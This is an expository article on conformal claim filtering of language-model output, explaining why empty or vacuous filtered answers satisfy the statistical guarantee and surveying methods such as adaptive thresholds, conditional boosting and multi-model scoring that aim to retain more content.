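# Empty and uninformative answers from conformal claim filtering of language-model output

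## How claim filtering works, and why an empty answer meets its guarantee

Conformal claim filtering is a statistical method for removing doubtful statements from text written by a language model. Language models often mix true and invented statements in the same fluent paragraph. The method splits a model's answer into separate claims, scores each claim on how likely it is to be true, and keeps only the claims that score above a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

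The advantage of claim filtering over other ways of catching errors is a mathematical guarantee. The operator chooses a probability, such as 90%, and the filtered answers will contain no unsupported claims at least that often on average. This holds for any language model and any way of scoring the claims, even a useless one.

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. A filter can therefore meet the guarantee by deleting everything, and at strict settings filters do delete a great deal. Some researchers consider an empty answer honest and aim to retain more content by improving the claim scores. Others would lower the promised probability, replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones that are more likely to be true, or change how the model generates its answer. All of these proposals respond to the same procedure and to some simple arithmetic that follows from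 it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which is older than modern language models, can turn any prediction program's single predictions into sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability. It treats the program as a black box. For example, if a program names the species of a bird in a photograph, conformal prediction returns a list of species long enough to include the right one in 90% of cases.

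To find out how long the list must be, the statistician sets aside a calibration set of photographs whose species are known. For each one, she notes how far down the program's ranking the right name appears. She then takes the length that would have sufficed for a little over 90% of these photographs and uses it for new ones. If the new photographs come from the same source as the old, that length will suffice about as often. Statisticians call this version, with its separate calibration set, split conformal prediction.

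A list of every bird species in the world also meets the guarantee, because it always contains the right name. A program that ranks the species well produces shorter lists, but the guarantee holds however well it ranks them.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the idea to text by letting each possible answer stand for the set of all statements that entail it, E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}, where the arrow means "entails". One of their example questions is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from the reference, so its set contains the reference and the answer is correct. "Lincoln was born in the United States" also follows from the reference, but it follows from many more statements too, so its set is larger. An answer's set grows with each detail the answer leaves out. The empty answer asserts nothing,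 so it follows from any statement and its set contains everything, which makes it the text equivalent of the list of all the birds.

### The filtering procedure

The procedure runs in six steps. The first four prepare the threshold, and the operator carries them out once.

1. Split each answer into claims. A claim is one statement that somebody could check separately. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 do the splitting.
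2. Give each claim a claim score, a number that is meant to be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. In one of their versions GPT-4 wrote five further answers to the same question, and the score counted how many of the five supported the claim.
3. Take a calibration set of n answers whose claims people, or another model, have checked against a reference. For each calibration answer i, record V(i), the highest score that any of its unsupported claims received. If all its claims are supported, V(i) is minus infinity.
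4. Arrange the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th one as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up. The allowed error rate is α, and 1 − α is the target level. If k comes out as n + 1, there is no such recorded score, and the threshold is infinite.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, and keep only the claims whose scores lie above the threshold.
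6. Merge the surviving claims into readable prose, again with a language model.

The number recorded in the third step, V(i), is the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim from answer i. Any threshold at or above V(i) removes them all, along with any supported claims that scored no higher than V(i). A lower threshold lets at least one unsupported claim through. Mohri and Hashimoto define V(i) as the smallest threshold from which every stricter threshold is also safe. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, define it as the maximum score among the unsupported claims, which gives the same number.

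Mohri and Hashimoto kept claims that scored at or above the threshold, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, kept only those strictly above it. The difference has no effect unless two scores are equal. A count out of five often produces ties, so Mohri and Hashimoto used a second score, GPT-4's stated confidence in the claim, to break them.

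The filter can only delete claims, not correct them or supply missing ones, so the best it can do with an answer that is wrong throughout is to remove all of it. The guarantee strictly covers only the surviving claims. It carries over to the finished prose only if the model that merges those claims into text adds nothing and drops nothing. Mohri and Hashimoto state this as an assumption and suggest showing users the claims next to the text.

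### The guarantee, and where its proof needs silence to count

An answer is fully supported if the reference supports every retained claim. The guarantee is that a new filtered answer is fully supported with probability at least 1 − α. This applies to whole answers, so an answer with thirty true claims and one false one counts as a failure, just as an answer with thirty false claims does. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn against reading the target level as the share of true claims.

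The proof's one assumption about the data is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) treats exchangeability as the basic model of the field. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the calibration questions are about famous people and the new questions are about obscure ones. It also fails if somebody has tuned the scoring rule on the answers in the calibration set, because those answers would then no longer resemble new ones.

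The new answer also has a value, V(n+1), which is unknown because nobody has checked its claims. Under exchangeability, and leaving ties aside, this value is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of all the values. It therefore falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration value with probability k/(n+1), and k was rounded up so that this fraction is at least 1 − α. Whenever V(n+1) falls in that range, every unsupported claim in the new answer scores at or below the threshold, and the filter deletes it. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that, if the recorded scores are all distinct, the probability of deleting every unsupported claim is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the procedure overshoots its target only slightly.

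The recorded values are not always distinct, because every calibration answer without an error has the same value, minus infinity. If the share of such answers is comfortably above the target level, the threshold is also minus infinity, and the filter deletes nothing. Empty answers are therefore a problem for targets that the unfiltered model does not reach.

The proof assumes that V exists for every answer. To ensure this, Mohri and Hashimoto require that the output assert nothing at the strictest threshold, and that an output asserting nothing count as following from any reference. If an empty answer counted as an error instead, an answer whose highest-scoring claim is false would have no safe threshold. A threshold below that claim's score would keep the false claim, and a threshold at or above it would delete the whole answer. Under their definition, even a flawless answer would have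 no safe threshold, since a strict enough threshold would empty it.

Because an empty answer counts as a success, the method can reach any target level with any model, however bad the model or its scores. If empty answers counted as failures and the highest-scoring claim were false in one answer out of five, no threshold could make more than 80% of answers fully supported, even if a separate threshold were chosen for each answer with full knowledge of which claims were true.

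Later generalisations keep the convention. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) extended the procedure from false claims to any measure of harm in the output, such as toxic content. They call this measure a loss, and assume that the method can always abstain with zero loss and that deleting claims never increases the loss. A loss that also penalised missing content would violate both assumptions.

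The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a filter may do much better than its target on one kind of question and much worse on another. It is an average across possible calibration sets too, while an operator normally has only one and keeps using it. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 annotated answers in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The rate of full support matched the target on average but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

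### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 19 calibration answers, and the two largest recorded scores are 0.82 and 0.97. Each is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in a different answer. With n = 19, k is 20 × (1 − α), rounded up. The operator now has two new answers to filter. One has four claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.40. The highest-scoring claim in the other has a score of 0.78.

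| Target level | k | Threshold | Answer scoring 0.95, 0.80, 0.71, 0.40 | Answer whose best score is 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 0.82 | keeps one claim | empty |
| 95% | 19 | 0.97 | empty | empty |
| 97% | 20 | infinite | empty | empty |

For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 18th of the 19 recorded scores, 0.82, and one claim out of about eight passes. At 95%, the threshold is the 19th score, 0.97, and no claims pass. At 97%, the calculation gives 19.4, which rounds up to 20, but there is no 20th score. The threshold is then infinite and every answer is empty. The filter still meets its guarantee, with a success rate of 100%.

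Even if all four claims in the first answer were true, the filter would delete three of them at the 90% target and all four at 95%. The cutoff depends on how highly the scoring rule rated false claims in the calibration answers, not on whether the new claims are true. At 95%, it is set by one false claim that scored 0.97 in one calibration answer. The cutoff would be the same if that claim were true and a careless checker had marked it as unsupported.

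Some studies do use calibration sets this small. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers in both of their studies. At a 95% target this gives k = 30, so their threshold was the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. A finite threshold needs an α of at least 1/(n+1), which means at least 19 calibration answers for a 95% target, 33 for 97% and 99 for 99%.

More calibration data removes the infinite thresholds and the dependence on a single unlucky answer, but it does not make the threshold low. With a very large calibration set, the 95% threshold settles at the score that the highest-scoring false claim exceeds in only one answer out of twenty. If the scoring rule scores a false claim very high in more than one answer out of twenty, the threshold will be very high and the filter will delete most true claims too, even if the operator pays people to check more answers.

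### What the guarantee implies for answers that are not empty

Users read the answers that say something, and for them the useful probability is a different one. Write S for the event that a filtered answer is fully supported and N for the event that it is non-empty. An answer can be fully supported because it is empty, which happens with probability 1 − Pr(N), or because it contains claims and all of them are supported, which happens with probability Pr(N) × Pr(S|N). The two cases exclude each other, so

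Pr(S) = 1 − Pr(N) + Pr(N) Pr(S|N).

Rehman and Yeh state this identity in their study of adaptive retrieval. The guarantee concerns the left-hand side. That value can be high because the answers are reliable or because Pr(N) is small, and it is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

Three measurements break down the total. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and it estimates Pr(N). Conditional full support is the share of non-empty answers that are fully supported, and it estimates Pr(S|N). Chen and colleagues call it non-vacuous empirical factuality. Claim retention is the share of an answer's original claims that survive filtering, averaged over answers. In the worked example at the 90% target, the non-empty rate is 50%. Claim retention is 25% for one answer and 0% for the other, which averages to 12.5%.

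An upper limit on errors among the non-empty answers follows directly. An answer that fails must contain something, so Pr(not S) = Pr(N) × Pr(not S|N). The guarantee keeps this product at or below α. Dividing by Pr(N) gives

Pr(not S|N) ≤ α / Pr(N).

The fewer answers the filter gives, the weaker the limit becomes. For a target level of 95%:

| Share of answers that are non-empty | Share of non-empty answers that may contain an error |
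|---|---|
| 100% | up to 5% |
| 50% | up to 10% |
| 25% | up to 20% |
| 10% | up to 50% |
| 5% | up to 100% |

α is the error rate that the guarantee allows. With a 95% target, 50 out of 1,000 answers may contain an unsupported claim. The 1,000 includes empty answers, so if 900 are empty, all 50 errors could be among the remaining 100. If the share of non-empty answers falls to α, every answer that a user sees could contain an unsupported claim and the guarantee would still hold.

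The limit describes the worst case, and a good scoring rule will stay well below it. The gap between the two probabilities still occurs in practice. In one configuration of their multi-hop study, at a 95% target, Rehman and Yeh found that 9.70% of answers were non-empty and that 71.72% of those were fully supported. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the convention "can artificially inflate" measured factuality when filtering is aggressive.

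### Meeting the target with a coin

The worst case in the table is easy to produce, even without claim scores. Suppose 60% of a model's unfiltered answers are fully supported. For each question, a filter tosses a fair coin three times. It shows the model's answer unchanged if all three tosses are heads, and shows nothing otherwise.

Three heads come up one time in eight, so about 875 of 1,000 questions get an empty answer. The other 125 get the model's raw text, which is fully supported in 75 cases and contains an error in 50. The convention counts empty answers as fully supported, so the total is 875 + 75 = 950, which meets a 95% target. The non-empty answers are fully supported 60% of the time, the same rate as before filtering, and their 40% error rate equals the limit α/Pr(N) = 0.05/0.125.

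The same calculation works for any model. If a share p of the raw answers is fully supported, a method that blanks answers at random meets the target as long as it shows no more than a share α/(1 − p) of them. With p at 60%, it could show a quarter of the answers at a 90% target and half at an 80% target.

The filter can meet its target without anyone knowing p. Suppose the scoring rule draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each answer and gives it to every claim in that answer. Calibration then determines what share of answers to empty. With p at 60%, a 95% target and enough calibration answers, the threshold settles at 0.875. Mohri and Hashimoto included random scores among their baselines, drawing one for each claim, and their theorem applies to random scores just as it does to GPT-4's.

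Random silence also reaches the target level, so reaching it does not show that a filter is useful. A scoring rule is useful if, at the same target, it keeps more content than random silence would, or if the content it keeps is more reliable than the model's raw answers. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that fewer than a third of GPT-4's raw biographies were free of error, and that filtering at an 80% target kept about half of their claims.

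### Four ways for a filtered answer to be of little use

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be so high that outputs are "uninformative or even empty". Empty outputs are the easiest useless outputs to recognise and count, but non-empty outputs can be useless too.

When the filter removes every claim, the user seldom sees a blank screen. For biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto instruct their merging model to reply that it does not know enough if no facts remain. In one case, GPT-4 wrote five sentences about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, and the filter deleted every claim in them. The user would have read a sentence professing uncertainty and recommending a search engine. This counts as a fully supported answer in the statistics, but whether it is also a fair one depends on what information the system had. Chen and colleagues give their models enough reference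 material to answer each question, and in that setting they regard an empty answer as a sign of failure.

Deletion can also leave correct text that doesn't answer the question. One mathematics problem in Mohri and Hashimoto's test was to find how many "treeks" weigh as much as one "squig". GPT-4 set up two correct equations but made a mistake in solving them and arrived at 10/3 instead of 3. The filter removed the wrong steps and the wrong result, leaving the two equations and a substitution of one into the other. These were all correct and might give a student a useful start, but they didn't include a final answer.

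Filtering can make an answer incoherent as well as remove its conclusion. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show a filtered solution in which one line equates two expressions, but the filter has deleted the line that introduced one of them. To address this, they judge each step together with the steps it depends on. They did not require the output to be relevant to the question, reasoning that the models they studied consistently attempt a relevant reply. That is reasonable for what a model writes, but it gives less assurance about the text that remains after filtering, because the filter may have deleted the part that answered the question.

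A statement may also be too general or too hedged to be wrong. A claim's specificity depends on how many alternatives it rules out. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" rules out 49 of today's states, while "Lincoln was born somewhere" rules out nothing. Splitting an answer into small claims tends to produce statements like the second. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, a filtered reply about the basketball player Donovan Mitchell reports his place in the draft and mentions that he is a person. If only the latter claim had survived, the answer would have counted as non-empty and fully supported, and therefore as a success in the non-empty rate. It would still have been vacuous, a term that covers empty answers as well as those too general or too hedged to help with the question.

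How easily such claims pass depends on the instructions given to the people or models who check them. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the subjective ones as supported. In Rehman and Yeh's studies, the checking model could mark a claim as irrelevant, and irrelevant claims counted as unsupported. A true but irrelevant claim therefore counts against the filter during calibration under that rule, but not under Mohri and Hashimoto's. As a result, the same target level may mean quite different things for two filters.

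Finally, the content may survive while the stated probability becomes too low to be informative. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering GPT-3.5's reply at a fixed target of 90% removed nearly all of it. Their own method, which adjusts the target to each question, kept almost the entire reply, with a stated probability of 63% that it contained no false claim. That probability is still useful to a patient. If the claim scores are only weakly related to the truth, however, keeping the text intact may require a much lower probability, and Cherian and colleagues concede that the output may then carry "a vacuous nominal guarantee". A medical answer guaranteed to be free of error with a probability of at least 10% could still be wrong nine times out of ten.

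## The view that silence is honest and better claim scores will restore content

One response to empty answers is to accept them for now. On this view, the operator should keep the target level unchanged and treat an empty answer as a fair report that the system had nothing reliable to offer. Effort should go into improving the claim scores, so that the filter deletes fewer true claims.

The target level usually comes from outside the filter. A hospital may want 95% of its answers about medication to be free of unsupported claims because a wrong dose can hurt a patient, and the harm is the same whether the claim scores are good or bad. If the hospital lowered its target because the filter was deleting too much, patients would read more text with more errors, and the scores would be no better. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026)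 object on these grounds to methods that let the target vary from question to question, which they consider unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee.

Another reason to work on the scores is that the guarantee holds for any claim score, so a researcher can swap one score for another and recalibrate without a new proof. Mohri and Hashimoto expected their results to improve in this way as others found better measures of a model's uncertainty.

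Another argument for filtering is that it makes the output more honest. A language model writes as fluently about an obscure athlete as about a president, so readers can't tell from the prose which claims are guesses. If a filter cuts the athlete's biography to two sentences and leaves the president's intact, readers can infer that the model was guessing more about the athlete.

### The evidence from GPT-4

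Mohri and Hashimoto warned that a filter might leave nothing useful, and then tested how often this happened. They had GPT-4 answer the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: names for short biographies, real Google search queries (Natural Questions), and mathematics problems (MATH). Mohri and Hashimoto checked every claim themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier studies.

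They compared five claim scores. Two were practical: GPT-4's stated confidence in a claim, and the number of extra answers, out of five, that supported it. A simple baseline ranked claims by their position in the answer, with earlier claims scoring higher. The random score marked the bottom of the range, and an "oracle" score, which gave every true claim a 1 and every false claim a 0, marked the top. Each answer took a turn as the test case, with the threshold coming from the others. The count of supporting answers did especially well:

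| Questions | Fully supported before filtering | Gain from filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 55 points | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 75% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| MATH | about 75% | about 15 points | about a tenth |

To see how an average loss of half the claims was distributed, Mohri and Hashimoto plotted the share removed from each biography at α = 0.2. Most biographies had lost around 50%, rather than half surviving whole and the other half vanishing. The biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, kept the claims about his newspaper, the subjects he covered, his books and his teaching. The biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian activist and historian, retained only his years of birth and death, his region and the fact that he was a political activist.

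Filters using random and oracle scores can keep very different amounts of content. Suppose every answer has ten claims, four of them false, and the target is 80%. With random scores between 0 and 1, all four false claims fall below a threshold t with probability t⁴. This probability reaches 80% only when t is about 0.946, so the filter keeps around 5% of both true and false claims. The oracle score keeps all six true claims, or 60% of the total. Both filters meet the target, so the difference in content comes entirely from the score.

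Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its own answer, divided by the number of claims. This made the losses more even across answers but removed slightly more claims on average. The top-ranked claim in every answer scores 1, so every answer keeps at least one claim as long as the threshold stays below 1. The threshold reaches 1 only if the top-ranked claim is false in more than roughly a share α of the calibration answers, so ranking can prevent empty answers at a fixed target when the top-ranked claims are reliable enough. However, ranking discards the difference between an answer the model is sure of and one it has largely guessed, and the argument from honesty depends on that difference.

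These 2024 results come from a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, and each dataset had only 50 answers. In later studies of biographies, the same method at the same 80% target kept far fewer claims. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found that it kept 18% of the claims in biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model. Noh and colleagues found that it kept 2% of the claims in a set of Wikipedia-based biographies. The three studies used different models, claim scores and labelling methods, so the later figures don't refute the earlier one. They do show that keeping half the claims was a result of one setup and shouldn't be expected from the method in general.

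### Thresholds that depend on the question

A single threshold meets its target only on average, so it may delete true claims about famous people while keeping false claims about obscure ones. Cherian and colleagues replaced it with a threshold that depends on features of the question and answer, such as the topic or the length of the text.

They fit this threshold by quantile regression. Ordinary regression predicts the average of a quantity from its features, whereas quantile regression predicts a level that the quantity stays below with a chosen probability. Here the quantity is V(i), the highest score of any unsupported claim in answer i, and at a 90% target the regression predicts the level that V stays below nine times in ten for answers with similar features. The new answer's own V is unknown, so the procedure adds the new answer to the regression with a trial value S. The threshold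 is the largest trial value that does not exceed the level the regression then predicts for that answer:

τ(X) = sup{S : S ≤ g_S(X)},

where X stands for the features of the new answer and g_S for the regression fitted with the trial value S.

If the features record which group a question belongs to, the target holds within each group and not only on average across all of them. But the groups cannot be made ever finer without making the output less informative. Cherian and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each individual question, with no assumptions about the data, would require vacuous output.

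To test the method on rare topics, they sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia, had GPT-3.5 write a short biography of each person, and used the January 2023 view count of the person's Wikipedia page as the feature. Their scores separated true claims from false ones less well here than on medical questions, so they relaxed the standard to allow up to three false claims in each filtered biography. Over 200 random splits of the data, the single threshold missed its target by amounts that varied with the page's popularity. The prompt-dependent threshold met the target at every level of popularity. It kept more claims about people whose pages were viewed often and fewer about those whose pages were rarely viewed.

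This is good evidence that silence can be honest, because the deletions shifted towards people the model was less certain about. It also means that someone who asks about a little-known person, and may have few other sources, gets less text than before.

Rubashevskii and colleagues removed the need to choose features by hand. They convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict from the embedding how strict the threshold needs to be for that kind of question. They divide the claim scores by this prediction to put all questions on a common scale, then calibrate one threshold on a separate set of answers. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the network isn't trained on the answers used for calibration.

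They tested this on 300 answers in each of eight categories, including biographies, landmarks, inventions and artworks, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. The target was for 80% of answers to be fully supported. With Mistral 7B, the single threshold reached 73% for landmarks and 86% for inventions, while the adaptive threshold reached 79% and 81%. With Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, the adaptive threshold raised the share for artworks from 65% to 81%.

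The adaptive threshold hardly changed the total amount of surviving text. The single threshold removed 82.2% of Mistral's correct claims and the adaptive one removed 82.0%. For Gemma, the figures were 81.3% and 80.7%. The average Mistral answer kept 3.73 claims with the adaptive threshold, up from 3.66 with the single one. The adaptive threshold deleted more claims about landmarks and fewer about inventions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

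The claim scores were weak. Rubashevskii and colleagues measured how well six scores picked out false claims, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score has an area of 1, and a random score has an area roughly equal to the share of claims that are false. For Mistral, the area was 0.19 for a random score and 0.36 for the best of the six. Roughly one in five of its claims was false, but the filter deleted more than four in five of all claims to catch enough of the false ones. Gemma made fewer errors, with an area of 0.14 for a random score, but its best score had an area of only 0.24, and it lost nearly as large a share of its correct claims as Mistral did. A more accurate model does not necessarily lose less to filtering, because the filter must still find the remaining errors.

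### Learning a score that keeps more

If moving the threshold recovers little text, the alternative is to change the claim score. Conditional boosting, the second method Cherian and colleagues proposed, automatically searches for a score that keeps as many claims as possible at a fixed target.

For medical questions, Cherian and colleagues started with four existing scores: agreement across repeated answers, the model's stated probability that the claim is true, the claim's position in the text, and the probability the model assigned to the single word "true" when asked to judge the claim. Boosting finds the weighted sum of these scores that lets the most claims through. This is complicated because changing the weights also changes the scores of the calibration answers, which moves the threshold that the new scores must pass. They worked out how the threshold responds to a small change in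 the weights, which let them improve the weights step by step by gradient descent. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually, so they replaced the yes-or-no decision about each claim with a smooth curve.

The learned score was trained on 1,421 questions kept apart from the calibration set to preserve exchangeability. At a 90% target with no false claims allowed, it kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the count of supporting answers used alone.

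Conditional boosting is "conditional" because it requires the reliability target to hold across the chosen features while it searches for a score. Without this requirement, a score could keep more text by making the filter less reliable on hard questions and more reliable on easy ones, with the average unchanged. In a test on artificial numerical data, an earlier boosting method that controlled only the average produced shorter prediction intervals, but they very often missed the true value where the data were noisiest. The coverage of conditional boosting's intervals stayed close to the target throughout.

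The safeguard can cancel the improvement. When Rubashevskii and colleagues applied conditional boosting to their own data, with the eight categories as groups, it removed more claims than the ordinary single threshold in all eight categories for Gemma and in six of eight for Mistral. The filtered answers were also fully supported slightly more often than the 80% target required. They suggest that enforcing the target in every group can make thresholds too cautious when data are limited. The improvement from 24% to 39% therefore depends on having enough labelled answers and initial scores with complementary information.

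### Asking several models

Scores based on one model's consistency can't detect an error that the model repeats. If a model has learned a wrong date of birth, it may give that date in all five extra answers, and the false claim then gets the highest possible score. If this happens in more than a share α of answers, the threshold rises to the top of the scale. A second model trained on different data may not make the same mistake.

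Noh and colleagues found that different models miss different false claims, and built MACI (Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference) around this finding. Three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, each rate how likely every claim is to be true, from 0 to 1. MACI then takes a weighted average of the ratings. The weights are chosen on separate labelled data to minimise the share of false claims that get through while letting through a set share of the true ones.

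MACI also changes the filtering rule. It sorts an answer's claims from most to least likely and computes a running product of their scores. Scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.40 give running products of 0.95, 0.76, 0.54 and 0.22. The filter keeps claims while the product stays at or above a calibrated threshold, so a threshold of 0.7 would keep the first two. At the boundary, a random draw determines whether the filter keeps one more claim, which brings the success rate closer to the target.

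If the scores were exact probabilities and the claims were independent, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. The product therefore accounts for the answer's length, unlike a threshold on individual claims. Thirty claims with a probability of 0.97 each would all pass an individual threshold of 0.9, although the chance that all thirty are true would be 40%. With a threshold of 0.7 on the product, eleven would pass. MACI calibrates a separate threshold for each group of questions, using labelled answers from that group, so the guarantee does not rely on the scores being exact or the claims being independent.

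Noh and colleagues filtered the same stored answers with MACI, the original single threshold, and the prompt-dependent thresholds of Cherian and colleagues at a fixed target. MedLFQA consists of medical questions, WikiBio of biographies, and ExpertQA of questions written by specialists in various fields. The table gives average claim retention over 30 trials. "Missed" means that the share of fully supported answers was more than one point below the target.

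| Questions | Target level | Single threshold | Prompt-dependent threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| MedLFQA | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| MedLFQA | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| WikiBio | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| WikiBio | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| WikiBio | 95% | 1% | 6% (missed) | 13% |
| ExpertQA | 80% | 13% | 18% | 45% |
| ExpertQA | 90% | 13% | 17% (missed) | 15% |
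| ExpertQA | 95% | 13% (missed) | 17% (missed) | 10% |

On medical questions at 90%, MACI kept half the claims, while the original method kept one in fifty. This is the best evidence that much of the loss came from poor scoring rather than from the guarantee itself. MACI was also faster than the prompt-dependent method because it rates each claim directly, without generating extra answers. It processed 500 biographies in about 600 seconds, compared with about 1,640 for the prompt-dependent method.

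Noh and colleagues also compared MACI with a version of the prompt-dependent method that lowers the target on some questions to keep more text. On WikiBio, they tuned that version to aim for the same retention as MACI. It kept 26% of claims, with 72% of answers fully supported, while MACI kept 28%, with 90% fully supported. At least on these biographies, better scoring kept a similar amount of text without weakening the guarantee.

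MACI differs from the older methods in its scores, its filtering rule and its grouping, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from each. In a separate test, Noh and colleagues found that retention rose when they replaced one model's scores with a plain average of several, and again when they optimised the weights, which supports the emphasis on scores. The results on ExpertQA are less encouraging, with MACI's retention falling from 45% at an 80% target to 15% at 90%. The single threshold produced about 91% fully supported answers whichever target they set, so it is a poor baseline on those questions.

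The test answers came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though Rubashevskii and colleagues used small open models. The 2026 studies test newer filters but not today's strongest models, so they do not show how much of those models' answers filtering would remove.

The figures also depend on calibration questions that resemble the ones users ask. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. At a 90% target, the share of fully supported answers fell to between 82% and 88%, depending on the group. Resampling the calibration answers to resemble the harder questions raised it to between 89% and 94%, but in two of the three groups the share of text retained fell from 57% to 35% and from 55% to 27%.

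### What better scores cannot restore

Noh and colleagues went some way towards proving that better scores mean more content. They compared a filter that uses estimated scores p̂ with one that uses p*, the true probability that each claim is correct given the question. Under a condition on how many claims have probabilities close to the threshold, the difference Δ in retention between the two filters satisfies

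Δ ≤ C · (E[(p̂ − p*)²])^(β/(β+2)).

The expectation is the average squared error of the estimated scores, C is a constant, and β is larger when fewer claims lie near the threshold. With β = 1, the exponent is one third, so cutting the average squared error to an eighth halves the bound. With β = 0, which allows any number of borderline claims, the bound does not shrink as the error falls. The proof covers a fixed threshold on individual claims, not the running product that MACI uses, so it supports the direction of the argument more than any particular figure.

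The theorem describes how close a filter comes to one with perfect probabilities, but even a filter with perfect probabilities may keep very little. Suppose an answer has ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the scoring rule gives each claim exactly that probability. At an 80% target, MACI's ideal rule keeps two of the ten claims, and occasionally a third, because three claims are all true only 73% of the time. At a 95% target, even one claim is too risky to show every time, so the rule shows one claim for half the questions and nothing for the other half. It removes this much even though the scores are exact and, on average, nine out of ten claims are true.

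Higher retention does not always mean fewer empty answers. In the same example, an operator could show all ten claims for 7.6% of questions and nothing for the rest. This also meets the 95% target, since all ten claims are true about 35% of the time. It retains 7.6% of claims, compared with 5% under the ideal rule, but leaves over 92% of answers empty instead of half. Conditional boosting maximises the total number of retained claims, so it could favour the emptier result.

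The scoring rule needs more information to keep more claims in such cases. Someone who sees only the question and a claim may give the claim a 90% chance of being true, while someone who has checked the right reference book would put the chance close to 0% or 100%. A verifier that checks each claim against a document can therefore recover text that refining the model's own confidence could not. Checking documents also changes when silence counts as honest. An empty answer is appropriate if no available source settles the question, but not if the system had already retrieved a document containing the answer.

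The filter uses only scores and a threshold, so it cannot distinguish these situations. Figures from Rubashevskii and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B imply that roughly four out of five deleted claims were correct. Telling the user that the system lacked the necessary knowledge would have been wrong for most of the deleted text.

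## The view that the promised level should fall before the content does

An operator without better claim scores can still keep more text by lowering the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues argue for this because they consider a nearly erased answer with a 90% guarantee less useful to a reader than an almost complete one with a valid 63% guarantee.

In the shingles example, GPT-3.5 answered the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" in four sentences. The first recommends the vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, the second describes two doses two to six months apart, the third gives the frequency as once in a lifetime, and the fourth advises consulting a healthcare provider. The filter with a 90% target removed nearly all of this answer, and the one with a 63% target kept almost all of it. The two also scored claims differently, since the 90% filter used the count of supporting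 answers and the 63% filter used the boosted score, so better scoring may account for some of the extra text.

With a fixed target, every answer carries the same probability, and the model's uncertainty shows only in how much text is missing. A reader who never saw the original can't tell how much was removed. If the operator fixes the amount of text instead, the uncertainty appears as a probability next to the answer, and the reader can decide whether it is high enough for their purpose.

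Keeping the text also brings the stated probability closer to the one that matters to readers, which is the probability that a non-empty answer is fully supported. At a 90% target with half the answers empty, the other half may be fully supported only 80% of the time. If 5% of answers labeled 63% were empty, the other 95% would be fully supported about 61% of the time.

### How the level adapts to the question

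Cherian and colleagues call their method level-adaptive conformal prediction. In the medical experiment it worked as follows.

1. Choose a retention goal. They aimed to keep at least 70% of each answer's original claims.
2. Find the error rate that each of a set of training answers needs. They fitted a filter on 720 answers at 50 error rates between 0 and 1, then applied it to other answers. For each of these, they recorded the smallest error rate at which the filter kept 70% of the claims and went on doing so at every higher rate.
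3. Learn to predict this error rate from features of the question and answer, such as their lengths, the source of the question, and the average and spread of the claim scores. The prediction for features X is α(X).
4. Calibrate the threshold on answers that played no part in the first three steps, using each answer's own α(X).
5. Filter the new answer with the resulting threshold, and report 1 − α(X) with it.

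The fourth step uses the same kind of quantile regression as the prompt-dependent thresholds, with a penalty that varies between answers. V is again the highest score of any unsupported claim in a calibration answer, and g is the threshold that the regression proposes for it. The penalty is

(1 − α(X)) · max(V − g, 0) + α(X) · max(g − V, 0).

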